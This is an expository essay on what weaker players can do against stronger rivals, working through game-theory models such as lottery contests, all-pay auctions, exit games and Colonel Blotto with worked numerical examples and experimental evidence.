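# Strategic Options for a Weaker Player Facing a Much Stronger One

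## What makes a player weaker, and what it can do

When two sides compete for the same thing, the weaker player is the one with the lower chance of winning if both compete as well as they can. A small state facing invasion is usually the weaker player, as is a new shop in a town that already has one, or a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) with a fraction of its rival's computing power. Most of the theory about what the weaker player should do comes from economists, who usually call the two sides the underdog and the favourite. Much of the historical evidence comes from political scientists who study wars between unequal states.

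Strength in this sense depends on the opponent. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) gives the example of Italy in 1935, which was weak compared with Nazi Germany and strong compared with Ethiopia. Weaker players also win more often than one might expect. The paper found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of wars between 1800 and 1998 in which its opponent had at least ten times its material power, computed as population multiplied by armed forces. The paper gives this threshold as five to one because it halves the stronger side's figure to account for big states' commitments elsewhere. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a reading note on Arreguín-Toft's later book, reproduces a breakdown by half-century. The weaker side's share of wins rose from 11.8% for 1800–1849 to 51.2% for 1950–1999, though the last figure rests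 on only 43 wars. Weaker sides probably won so often both because population and soldiers are a poor measure of strength and because many chose their strategy well.

### The basic vocabulary, in two small games

A game is a situation in which what one side should do depends on how another side will respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, since the person may try to dodge. The players are the ones who make decisions, and a player's payoff is how well it does in the end, minus its costs.

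Rasmusen (2005) uses an example called Boxed Pigs in *The Rules of the Game*. A big pig and a small pig share a box with a panel at one end and a food dispenser at the other. Pressing the panel releases 10 units of food and uses 2 units of the presser's energy. The small pig eats 4 units if it reaches the food first, 3 if they arrive together, and only 1 if the big pig arrives first. The payoffs are as follows, with the big pig's first.

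| | Small pig presses | Small pig waits |
|---|---|---|
| Big pig presses | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Big pig waits | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the other player does. The small pig's best response is always to wait, because it then gets 4 instead of 1 if the big pig presses, and 0 instead of −1 if the big pig waits. Since the small pig will wait, the big pig does better to press and get 4 than to wait and get 0. "Big pig presses, small pig waits" is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

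So the small pig does as well as the big one because of its weakness. It would lose by pressing the panel alone, so the big pig cannot hope to outwait it. This result depends on the big pig being unable to guard the food while it is at the panel. Rasmusen gives a commercial parallel in which a big company pays heavily to introduce granola bars. A small company might then sell its own bars to the customers this creates, unless the big one can shut it out.

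When players move one after another, game theorists find the equilibrium by backward induction. They work out what the last player to move would do, then step back to the move before. Rasmusen's example is a newcomer deciding whether to open a dry cleaner's in a town that already has one. If the newcomer enters and the incumbent starts a price war, the newcomer can expect to lose $118,000 and the incumbent $68,000. If the incumbent keeps its prices high, each can expect to make $82,000. A newcomer that treats the incumbent's reply as a coin toss expects to lose $18,000, so it stays out.

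The newcomer can predict the incumbent's reply. The incumbent would have made $282,000 with the town to itself, so it has good reason to threaten a price war beforehand. The threat is not credible, because once the newcomer is in, the incumbent does better with high prices. The newcomer should therefore enter, even though it is the weaker player and the incumbent would survive any price war. This conclusion depends on the payoffs. An incumbent with shops in ten other towns might fight the first newcomer to frighten off the rest.

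### How effort turns into chances of winning

Economists call a competition a contest when each side tries to win a prize by spending something it cannot get back. What a side spends, such as money, troops, computing power or time, is its effort. A contest success function turns the two sides' efforts into their chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a factory's production function, except that the output is a probability and more effort by one side lowers the other's chance.

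In the simplest case, the lottery contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that puts in 40 units against 60 wins 40% of the time. In an all-pay auction, the side with the higher effort always wins and neither side gets its effort back, so 41 beats 40 as surely as 60 does.

These are two points on one scale. If the efforts are e₁ and e₂, the first side's chance is

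e₁^μ / (e₁^μ + e₂^μ)

where μ measures how little luck there is. At μ = 0 effort makes no difference, at μ = 1 the contest is a lottery, and as μ grows without limit it becomes an all-pay auction. The side that spends 40 against 60 has a 31% chance at μ = 2, 12% at μ = 5 and less than 2% at μ = 10. Other things equal, a side that expects to be outspent should prefer a noisy contest.

Some contests end with no winner. Jia and colleagues describe a version that allows for a draw by adding a constant to the total effort in the denominator. If that constant is 100 in a lottery contest with efforts of 60 and 40, the stronger side wins 30% of the time, the weaker side wins 20%, and nobody wins the other 50%. A draw is enough for a defender who only needs the attack to fail. In other versions, the chances depend on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio, and even a side that makes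 no effort can have some chance of winning.

It is often hard to tell which function describes a real contest. In their survey *Experimental Research on Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) note that researchers studying wars, elections and patent races can often observe only who won, not how much effort each side made, so an adviser usually has to judge how much luck is involved. They also report that people in laboratory lottery contests tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount, so a weaker player should allow for a rival that overspends.

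### Kinds of weakness

Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, write a contestant's expected payoff as

chance of winning × value of the prize − cost of effort

A player can be at a disadvantage in any of these terms, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

A small budget limits a player's effort, which hurts only if the player would otherwise want to spend more. In that case, it can spend in fewer places or seek money from others.

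A player with higher costs pays more for the same effort, as when one company pays more than another for the same chips. According to *Success in contests*, a contestant with a large enough cost advantage is always more successful. A player with much higher costs is therefore unlikely to overcome the disadvantage by trying harder, and needs a cheaper way to compete.

Valuing the prize less has the same effect in the formula as having higher costs. A player with double the normal cost per unit of effort will choose the same effort as one with normal costs who values the prize half as much. But it may be worth it for the high-cost player to work on reducing its costs, whereas a player that does not much want the prize should consider letting the other side have it, ideally in return for something.

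A late start is a different kind of disadvantage because it can fade. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) represents a head start as a fixed amount added to what a contestant's effort contributes. Suppose the leader (the side ahead in a race) begins a lottery contest with 10 units. If both sides then add 10, the leader's chance of winning is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If both add 100, it is 110 out of 210, or about 52%. By contrast, a side whose every unit of effort counts double has a 67% chance in both cases. The laggard (the side behind) may therefore do well in a long race if it can keep matching the leader's effort. But it may also give up first, as in the patent race models described by Chowdhury and colleagues, where a large enough lead makes the other side drop out.

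Having less information than the opponent matters a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others. In 1943 the Japanese general Imamura had to choose a northern or a southern route for sending troops to New Guinea, and the American general Kenney had to choose where to search for them. In Rasmusen's account, the northern route meant one or two days of bombing, depending on where Kenney looked first, and the southern route two or three. Imamura went north and Kenney, who could work this out, searched north. If Kenney had broken the Japanese code and read the plan, Imamura should still have gone north, and the result would have been the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an opposite case, in which a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. If the pursuer learns which bridge the fugitive will cross, the fugitive dies. Secrecy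 is valuable in games like this one, where the best plan is to be unpredictable.

Finally, a player may be less able to survive a loss. The formula averages over wins and losses, which is fine for a player that can absorb a loss and try again. A newcomer with $100,000 in the bank cannot absorb a loss of $118,000, however good the odds, so it should turn down some gambles that would be sensible for a richer rival.

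That last weakness can also be a source of strength, because a side fighting for its survival will put up with more. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) uses this to explain why the big powers lost in Algeria and Vietnam. Their own survival was not at stake, so each war competed with their other goals for money and political support, and without a quick victory they became divided at home. Invasion united the weaker side and made it willing to endure very heavy losses.

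Arreguín-Toft accepts part of this, but objects to inferring how much a side cares from how powerful it is. Strong states sometimes act as if their survival were at stake when it is not. Britain fought two tiny republics in southern Africa because it had convinced itself that its empire depended on the sea route to India. Mack's account also does not explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weaker sides have won more often over time when the ratio of power is held constant. Arreguín-Toft thinks the match between the two sides' strategies predicts the outcome better. These seem like good objections to guessing the stronger player's resolve from its power, but they don't refute the more modest point that resolve matters. A weaker player should look for direct evidence of it, such as what the other side has already given up to stay in the conflict.

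### Three kinds of prize

Some prizes, like a patent or a single contract, go entirely to one winner, and the loser gains nothing from its effort. Others, like a market or a stretch of territory, can be divided. The mathematics can be the same for both, because a contest success function can represent either a player's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. A 20% chance of winning a whole market is worth the same on average as a certain 20% share, but the two are very different for a player that could not survive getting nothing. The sides can also bargain over how to split a divisible prize. Even when the prize is indivisible, they may be able to arrange a side-payment, in which the winner compensates the loser.

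In the third case, the competition damages the prize. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) allows for this by letting the prize's value depend on everyone's effort. In a lottery contest for a prize worth 100, with efforts of 30 and 20, the expected payoffs are 30 for the stronger player and 20 for the weaker. If each unit of effort by either side destroys half a unit of the prize, the prize shrinks to 75 and the payoffs fall to 15 and 10.

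At the extreme, competing may destroy the players too, as in a nuclear war or, some researchers fear, a race to build advanced AI that nobody can control. Rasmusen suggests thinking first of the Prisoner's Dilemma when a conflict hurts everyone in it. Two prisoners can each blame the other or stay silent. Each does better by blaming, whatever the other does, so both blame and serve eight years each, when they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent. A prisoner who stays silent while the other blames him gets ten years, the worst result, so restraint requires an agreement that binds both sides.

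I don't think every ruinous contest has this form. If shared ruin is worse than losing, and one side's restraint makes ruin much less likely, the weaker player may gain by holding back even if the stronger player does not.

### The options

The table lists the main choices open to a weaker player. The player can combine them, and will often want to build a threat or an alliance before it starts to bargain.

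| Option | What the weaker player does | Question that decides whether it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Compete everywhere | Opposes the stronger player on every front | Is the gap small enough, or luck important enough, for the likely gain to repay the effort? |
| Concentrate | Puts its effort into a few places and gives up the others | Would winning in those few places be worth having? |
| Commit | Makes a choice in advance that the other side can see and that it cannot cheaply undo | Will the stronger player see it in time, and is its best response then to hold back? |
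| Chase | Stays in a race from behind | Can it catch up before the leader's advantage settles the race? |
| Deter | Makes the expected cost of an action exceed the stronger player's gain from it | Would the weaker player want, or be forced, to carry out its threat? |
| Ally | Joins forces with others | Who else loses if the stronger player wins, and will they help when helping is expensive? |
| Bargain | Settles for a share or a payment | Is there a deal that both sides prefer to competing, and would both keep it? |
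| Decline | Stays out, leaves, or stops while still able to go on | Does it expect to end up better off without competing? |

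## Deciding whether the contest is worth entering

A weaker player's expected gain from competing depends on what both sides spend, so it has to work out how much its opponent will spend before deciding whether to enter. If competing is worth less than staying out, it should stay out, even with a fair chance of winning.

### Solving the lottery contest

Suppose a prize is worth 4 to the stronger player and 1 to the weaker, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) writes a player's payoff in a lottery contest as

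value of the prize × (own effort ÷ total effort) − cost per unit × own effort

Valuing the prize less has the same effect on effort as having higher costs, so the efforts and chances below also apply when both sides value the prize equally but one side's costs are four times the other's.

Call the stronger player's effort S and the weaker player's W. When the weaker player adds a little effort, its chance of winning rises at the rate S/(S + W)². This rate falls as W grows, so it should keep adding effort until the next unit gains only as much as it costs:

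1 × S/(S + W)² = 1

The same reasoning for the stronger player, which gains 4 by winning, gives

4 × W/(S + W)² = 1

Together these mean that S = 4W, so total effort is 5W. Putting this into the first equation gives 4W = 25W², so W = 0.16 and S = 0.64.

The weaker player makes 0.16 of the 0.80 units of effort, so it wins 20% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, while the stronger player's is 0.8 × 4 − 0.64 = 2.56. Each payoff equals the value of the prize times the square of the chance of winning, as in any two-player lottery contest with constant unit costs.

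The weaker player should therefore stay out if entering costs more than 0.04 on top of its effort. Suppose a small engineering firm is competing for a contract worth $1 million to it and $4 million to a larger rival. The small firm should spend $160,000 on its bid and can expect to gain $40,000 on average, although four times in five it will lose the $160,000. If it first had to buy a $50,000 safety certificate that it needed for nothing else, it should not bid. It could wrongly decide to buy the certificate if it multiplied its 20% chance of winning by $1 million, got $200,000, and forgot to subtract the cost of the bid.

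The $40,000 expected gain is probably too high, because players tend to overspend in lottery contests. If the large firm spent $810,000 instead of $640,000, the small firm's best bid would fall to $90,000 and its expected gain to $10,000. The figures would also change if one firm had to commit its effort first. They apply only when a loser loses nothing beyond its effort, so they don't fit a contest that could ruin both sides.

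### Solving the all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, each side has to vary its effort unpredictably. If the weaker player always spent 0.5, the stronger one would spend slightly more and win every time, and the weaker player would then do better to spend nothing.

The weaker player will never spend more than 1, because the prize is worth only 1 to it. The stronger player can therefore guarantee a payoff of about 3 by spending just over 1. In equilibrium, it gets the same 3 on average by spending a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The weaker player then breaks even on average whatever it spends, up to 1. For example, if it spends 0.3, it has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 1.

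The stronger player will be content with this only if the weaker player stays out three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks its effort at random between 0 and 1. An effort of 0.6 then gives the stronger player a 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9 probability of winning, which is worth 3.6, or 3 after subtracting the effort. Any other effort up to 1 also gives 3. The weaker player wins half the times it competes, so it wins one time in eight overall. Its average effort is also one-eighth, and its average net gain is zero.

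*Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2024) gives the weaker player's chance of staying out as 1 minus the ratio of the weaker player's value for the prize to the stronger player's. The table applies this formula and the lottery formulas as the gap between the two values grows, with the prize always worth 1 to the weaker player.

| Worth of the prize to the stronger player | Lottery: weaker player's effort | Lottery: its chance of winning | Lottery: highest entry cost worth paying | All-pay: its chance of staying out | All-pay: its chance of winning |
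|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.11 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 | 89% | 6% |

In the all-pay auction, the highest entry cost worth paying is zero in every row. This can be a worry even if luck plays some part in the contest. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) cites a result by Alcalde and Dahm that when μ, the power to which efforts are raised, is 2 or more, there is an equilibrium with the same average spending as in the all-pay auction.

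These entry rules assume that the stronger player can see it has a rival. If it believed the weaker player had stayed out, it would have no reason to spend much, and the weaker player could win the whole prize with a small hidden effort.

They also assume that each side knows what the prize is worth to the other, which Kirkegaard thinks is rarely realistic. In Kirkegaard's version of the all-pay auction, each side knows its own value but only the probabilities of the other's. The weaker side then always makes some effort, unless the prize is worthless to it, because it may want the prize more than its opponent does. It can also expect a net gain. If two equal sides become slightly unequal, both make more effort on average, whereas with full knowledge the stronger side would make the same effort and the weaker side less. So a weaker player has a better reason to enter if its strength is hard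 to judge.

### Does inequality discourage effort?

Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for a fall in effort caused by inequality between contestants. In the usual explanation, the weaker player cuts back because its effort does less to improve its chance of winning, and the stronger player then relaxes because it can win with less effort. The stronger player's response matters most to a weaker player deciding whether to enter, because the weaker player can expect to gain more if the stronger one relaxes.

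March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested this with 192 students at the Technical University of Munich. Each student played 30 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. Both students started each round with 600 points, which they could keep or spend on lottery tickets. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In half of the sessions, everyone got one ticket per point. In the others, one student in each pair got two tickets per point. In equilibrium, this advantage lowers each student's spending from 25% of the prize to 22%.

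| Average points spent, later rounds | Prize of 200 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opponents | 60.3 | 260.3 |
| Weaker student | 54.0 | 191.2 |
| Stronger student | 58.7 | 259.0 |

With the large prize, the weaker students spent 27% less than students in equal contests, while the stronger ones hardly cut back. With the small prize, the weaker students' cut was statistically significant only after March and Sahm controlled for differences between the students. They suggest that people who expect to win find losing more painful and keep spending to avoid it.

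The weaker students' reaction was quite sensible. Against an opponent who spends 259 points and gets two tickets per point, the best reply is to spend about 202, for an expected gain of 79 points. If the stronger students had spent less, as they should in equilibrium, the expected gain would have been 111.

It is less clear whether the weaker students were still learning. Their average spending on the large prize rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. But March and Sahm had the students swap roles halfway through, and the more cautious half played the weaker side first, so some of the rise may come from bolder students taking over that side.

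In most other experiments, the effect falls more heavily on the weaker side, according to the survey by Chowdhury and colleagues. This may change when the gap is very large. March and Sahm cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which a twofold cost advantage discouraged only the weaker side, while a fourfold one made both sides spend less. The weaker player in the 4-to-1 contest therefore has some reason to hope that its opponent will also spend less.

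The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is about golf. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When Woods played, the other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, and Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained it.

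Connolly and Rendleman (2014), in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, argue that Brown's design was flawed and that the effect disappears when the design is corrected. One of their objections is that everyone in a tournament faces the same conditions, so 140 scores spoiled by a windy weekend are closer to one piece of evidence than to 140. They also found that the result was sensitive to which tournaments Brown included.

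Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) repeated the study with a larger sample in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* Highly ranked golfers scored 0.68 strokes worse in the first round when Woods played, with a standard error of 0.35 after allowing for shared conditions. Over the whole tournament they scored 1.1 strokes worse, but the standard error was about 1.0, so this could easily be chance. Babington and colleagues found no robust effect on top competitors in women's golf or in men's and women's alpine skiing, although each had a dominant star. Unranked men were about 8 percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when the champion Hermann Maier took part.

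The best golfers may show a small effect in the first round, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Golf is also an odd test of the theory because so many players win something. The winner of a men's professional tournament gets 18% of the prize money, the runner-up gets 10.8%, and about half the field gets paid, so a golfer with no hope of beating Woods still has a good reason to try. Likewise, a weaker player with no hope of first place should find out what second place is worth before deciding to stay out.

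The theoretical support is also weaker than the usual account suggests. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that inequality can lower or raise total effort, depending on the contest and the baseline for comparison. In the 4-to-1 lottery contest, for example, total effort is 0.8. If both sides valued the prize at 1, total effort would be 0.5, and raising one side's value to 4 increases it because the stronger player spends much more and the weaker player only a little less. But if both sides valued the prize at 2.5, the average of 4 and 1, total effort would be 1.25, so inequality lowers it.

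Drugov and Ryvkin found only one widely used model, counting equivalent forms as one, in which both sides cut their effort as is usually described. March and Sahm used that model. In two of Drugov and Ryvkin's other examples, one side tries harder as the other eases off. This argument is about total effort, which matters most to whoever is running the contest. The weaker player still cuts back in the 4-to-1 contest, and would be right to, but it can't assume that the stronger player will do the same.

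The leader's effort can even help the laggard by making the laggard's own effort more effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026) call this empowerment in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*. A small company might be in this position if a big rival's advertising taught customers to want a new kind of product. Sorokin and Matros point out that lottery contests assume the opposite, suppression, in which each extra unit of the laggard's effort does less as the leader's effort increases.

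### When cheaper effort backfires

Reducing the weaker player's cost of effort usually helps it. If its unit cost halves in the 4-to-1 lottery contest, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 33% and its expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.11. In the all-pay auction, the same reduction does not raise its expected payoff. It stays out half the time instead of three-quarters and wins a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, but the added cost of competing cancels the gain. A subsidy in that auction raises its payoff only if it makes the weaker player stronger than its opponent.

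Betto and Thomas show that lower effort costs can even leave a player worse off. They study all-pay auctions in which one side's effort affects what the prize is worth to the other, as when fighting over a territory damages it. In their example, an effort of s costs one player s and the other s². Neither ever exerts an effort above 0.9, so the second player's cost is always lower for the same effort. An effort of 0.8, for instance, costs it 0.64 instead of 0.8. But above an effort of 0.5, each extra bit of effort costs the second player more than it costs the first.

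The high-cost player is therefore more willing to make very large efforts. These efforts sharply reduce the prize's value to the low-cost player, who then competes less. If the reduction is large enough, the high-cost player has a positive expected payoff and the low-cost player has an expected payoff of zero.

Suppose a sponsor tries to help the high-cost player by giving it the cheaper technology, so that its cost is also s². The two players are now identical, and identical players in an all-pay auction compete away their expected gains, so the sponsor's help reduces the player's expected payoff to zero.

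This reversal is probably rare, because it requires one side's effort to reduce the prize's value to the other. Betto and Thomas prove that it can't occur if the two sides value the prize equally and one side's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. A weaker player should be wary of help that makes small efforts easier but large efforts harder to increase, especially if its willingness to escalate is what deters its opponent.

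When fighting damages the prize, defending it can also be more worthwhile than attacking it. In Betto and Thomas's model of an invasion, the attacker's effort destroys part of the territory the attacker wants. If effort costs both sides the same and each unit of the attacker's effort destroys at least as much value as it costs, the attacker wins less than 31% of the time.

### Outlasting a larger rival

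Being small can be an advantage in a contest over who can hold out longer. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, analysed a market in which demand keeps shrinking until it can no longer support every firm. Each firm must either run its whole plant or close it. If the firms have the same cost per unit, the largest one leaves first.

Erlei and Springmann (2006), in *Small is Successful!?*, built a laboratory market in which a small firm produces 10 units per period and a large one 17. Each unit of capacity costs 6 per period, and demand falls by 10% per period. If both firms stay, they make money until period 3 and lose money from period 4 on. Alone in the market, the large firm could stay profitable until period 6 and the small one until period 10.

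The large firm will certainly close by period 7, when it would lose money even as a monopolist. So if both firms are still in the market in period 6, the small one should accept a loss of about 15, because it will then earn more than 50 alone. The large firm would lose about 26 in period 6 with no later profits to offset the loss, so it should close at once. The same argument applies one period earlier, in period 5, and then in period 4. The large firm should therefore leave as soon as the two firms start losing money, which gives the small firm the market to itself for seven periods.

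That is mostly what happened. The large firm closed in period 4 in 78% of cases and in period 5 or 6 in another 16%, perhaps hoping that the small firm would give in. In 93.5% of cases, the small firm lasted until period 11, when it should close.

But the small firm needs enough money to survive the wait. In another version, Erlei and Springmann made the small firm close if its accumulated losses exceeded 14, and gave the large one a limit of 75. The small firm would lose about 5 in period 4 and 10 in period 5, so it could not survive both. This limit also allows equilibria in which the small firm leaves first. It left in period 4 or 5 in 59% of cases, and lasted until period 11 in only 37%.

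The result can also reverse if the large firm has much lower unit costs, although Ghemawat and Nalebuff's examples suggest that the gap would need to be surprisingly big. If firms can close part of a plant, the large firm doesn't have to leave. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990), the large firm shrinks first, until it is the size of its smaller rival.

Evidence from real industries is less clear-cut than the model. Erlei and Springmann cite a study of British steel castings in which diversified and financially strong firms were more likely to close plants, and a study of American cotton textiles that found no uniform pattern. The model is most useful to a small firm that could survive on what remains of the market, has the reserves to wait, and faces a rival that knows both facts. It should not be applied to research races, where the laggard may be the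 one that drops out.

### Signs of a wrong decision to enter

A few things suggest that a player is in a contest it should have avoided, or is about to enter one.

- The stronger player is spending as much as the whole prize is worth to the weaker one. In a lottery contest, no effort by the weaker player can then repay its cost.
- The weaker player's own budget has crept up. In the 4-to-1 lottery contest it should spend 0.16. If it spends 0.36 against the stronger player's 0.64, it wins 36% of the time and makes nothing, and beyond that it loses money on average even though its chance of winning keeps rising.
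- It responds to a surge in the rival's effort with a surge of its own. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same pairs competed for 20 periods. When a rival's effort was so high that the best reply was close to zero, people tended to spend far more than that.
- Its reasons are mainly about beating the rival. Chowdhury and colleagues list the joy of winning and the wish to come out ahead of the opponent among the explanations for overspending. A company or government may really care about these things, but it should decide beforehand how much it would pay for them.
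- It stays because of what it has already spent.

Money already spent is gone whether the player stays or leaves, so only future costs and gains should count. People find it hard to ignore past spending, perhaps more so when they are losing. In the two-stage contests of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), participants who had spent more in the first stage also spent more in the second. The pattern was clear among laggards but too weak among leaders to rule out chance. Participants cut their spending only once the gap between them was fairly large, and by less than in equilibrium.

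Ignoring past spending can also lead a player to stay in the contest. If the small engineering firm has already made the mistake of buying the $50,000 certificate, bidding is still worth $40,000 to it, so it should bid. But it should pull out if it then learns that the large firm will spend $1 million or more.

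## Choosing where to spend limited resources

A weaker player that chooses to compete often has to do so in several places at once. The standard model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921. Two sides each divide a fixed budget among several fields, which might be battlefields, sales regions or parts of a computer network. They choose at the same time, and whichever side puts more into a field wins it. Each side tries to maximise the total value of the fields it wins. Unspent resources are worth nothing, so each side only has to decide where to spend its budget.

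### A small example

Suppose two design firms are preparing proposals for four equally valuable contracts, all due on the same day. The small firm has 50 hours of staff time and the large one has 100. Whichever firm spends more hours on a proposal wins that contract.

If the large firm can predict how the small one will divide its hours, the small firm wins nothing. If the small firm always spends 25 hours on each of the first two contracts, the large firm can spend 26 on each of those and 24 on each of the others, and win all four. Spreading the hours evenly is no better, because 12.5 hours on each contract lose to 25. This is why Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, call randomisation a practical necessity and not just a mathematical convenience. Announcing an allocation in advance would be a mistake in this game, though a side may have reasons to do so in other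 situations.

The small firm should instead pick two of the four contracts at random and ignore the others. It should spend a random number of hours between 0 and 50 on one of them and the rest of its time on the other. If the large firm spends 25 hours on a contract, it has a 75% chance of winning, because it always wins when the small firm has skipped that contract and wins half the time otherwise. Each hour above or below 25 raises or lowers that chance by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 50 hours. The large firm therefore wins three contracts on average with its 100 hours, however it divides them, as long as it spends no more than 50 on any one contract. The small firm wins one on average.

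The small firm can't expect more than this if the large firm also plays well. For example, the large firm could group the contracts into two pairs and divide 50 hours at random between the two contracts in each pair. Each hour the small firm spent on a contract would then add two percentage points to its chance of winning that contract, so its 50 hours would win one contract on average, however it divided them.

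Against that opponent, the small firm would do just as well by working on all four contracts. It skips some contracts so that it can sometimes spend a lot of hours on the others. If it never spent more than 25 hours on any contract, the large firm could spend 25 hours on each and win them all.

The large firm could also spend 25 hours on each contract every time, because the small firm can't beat that on two contracts. But if the small firm had 60 hours, it could spend 26 on each of two contracts and win both, so the large firm would have to be unpredictable too.

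### The general rule

General Lotto is a simpler version of the game in which each side only has to keep to its budget on average. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) gives the result for any two budgets. If the weaker player has a budget of b and the stronger player has a, the weaker player wins

b / (2a)

of the total value. Half the stronger player's budget is therefore enough to win 25% of the value, and a tenth is enough to win 5%.

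*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) describes the strategies that lead to this result. The stronger player spends a random amount on every field, between zero and twice that field's proportional share of its budget. The weaker player leaves each field empty with probability 1 − b/a, where b is its own budget and a is the stronger player's, and otherwise picks a random amount from the same range. With a tenth of the stronger player's budget, it leaves 90% of the fields empty on average and competes on equal terms in the rest.

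Most real budgets limit what a player can spend each time the game is played, as in Blotto. Bichler and Ghosh show that with n equally valuable fields, the same strategies still work if the weaker player's budget, b, is at least 2/n of the stronger player's budget, a. A player with half the opponent's budget therefore needs at least four fields, and one with a tenth needs at least 20. If the fields differ in value, the most valuable one must be worth no more than b/(2a) of the total value.

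If there are too few fields, the stronger player can win all of them. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, studies the version in which resources come in whole units, such as ships or people. The weaker player wins nothing if it has fewer units in total than the stronger player can put on each field at once. For example, a player with 20 units can put 5 on each of four fields, so an opponent with 4 units can't win or tie any of them. An opponent with 5 units could tie one field against this even split. Dziubiński also gives exact solutions for most larger forces, but not for some that are only slightly larger, such as 6 or 7 units against 20. When resources are freely divisible, Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm can approximate an equilibrium as closely as desired for any budgets.

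A weaker player should avoid round numbers if it can, because an opponent who expects them can win a field by spending slightly more. In a two-field example by Bichler and Ghosh, both sides choose only from evenly spaced amounts and play an equilibrium of that restricted game. However fine the spacing, one side could still gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an amount in between.

### Opening new fields

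A player that would otherwise be shut out can try to create more places to compete. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) adds a stage before the Blotto game in which either side can add fields. In equilibrium, the weaker player adds fields if the gap in resources is large enough, and the stronger player never does. More fields spread the stronger player's forces more thinly, so the weaker player happens to have the larger force in more places.

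The player with 4 units against 20 can win nothing when there are four fields. With six fields, the stronger player would need 24 units to put 4 on each, so it has to leave some fields open to attack.

Adding fields helps only up to a point. Once a player with a tenth of its opponent's budget has 20 equal fields, adding more won't raise its share of the total value above 5%, though it may still gain if the new fields make the total larger. The new fields also have to matter to the stronger player. If a small retailer opens a shop in a town that a big chain doesn't care about, it may win the town, but the chain won't move staff there from its other stores. Bringing in an ally can have the same effect as opening a field, but it also raises the question of what the ally wants.

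### When the number of fields won matters

So far, each field has been worth something by itself. But an attacker may need only one way into a computer network. Suppose the attacker has 50 units, the defender has 100, there are four entry points, and the defender wins ties. The attacker should put all 50 units into one entry point chosen at random. The defender can put 50 units on at most two entry points, so the attack succeeds at least half the time.

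A player that needs most of the fields is in a much worse position. The small design firm's plan never wins more than two contracts, so it would be useless if the firm needed three to stay in business. Before choosing where to spend, a weaker player should find out how many fields it needs.

### When chance decides each field

In Blotto, the weaker player does well to concentrate its resources on a few fields because the side with even slightly more resources in a field always wins it. If luck matters enough, the weaker player should spread its resources instead.

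Suppose each of four contracts is a lottery contest and the large firm spends 25 hours on each. If the small firm spends 12.5 hours on each, it has a one-third chance of winning each contract and wins 1.33 on average. If it instead spends 25 hours on each of two, it has an even chance of winning each and wins only one on average. The first few hours spent on a contract raise the chance of winning it the most, so the small firm wins more on average by competing for all four.

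*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) cites a proof by Friedman that in this version both sides should divide their budgets equally among equally valuable fields, however unequal those budgets are. The weaker player then wins b/(a + b) of the value, always more than in General Lotto.

| Weaker player's budget as a share of the stronger player's | Larger force wins: share of fields left empty | Larger force wins: share of value won | Lottery in each field: share of value won |
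|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 9% |

Many real contests fall between these two cases. Suppose μ, the power to which efforts are raised, is 2 instead of 1, and the rival spends 25 hours on each contract. The small firm then wins 0.8 contracts on average if it spreads its hours evenly, and still wins one on average if it concentrates on two. The two plans are equally good when μ is about 1.6. An adviser who can't estimate μ can ask whether a slightly larger effort would reliably win a field. If so, the weaker player should concentrate.

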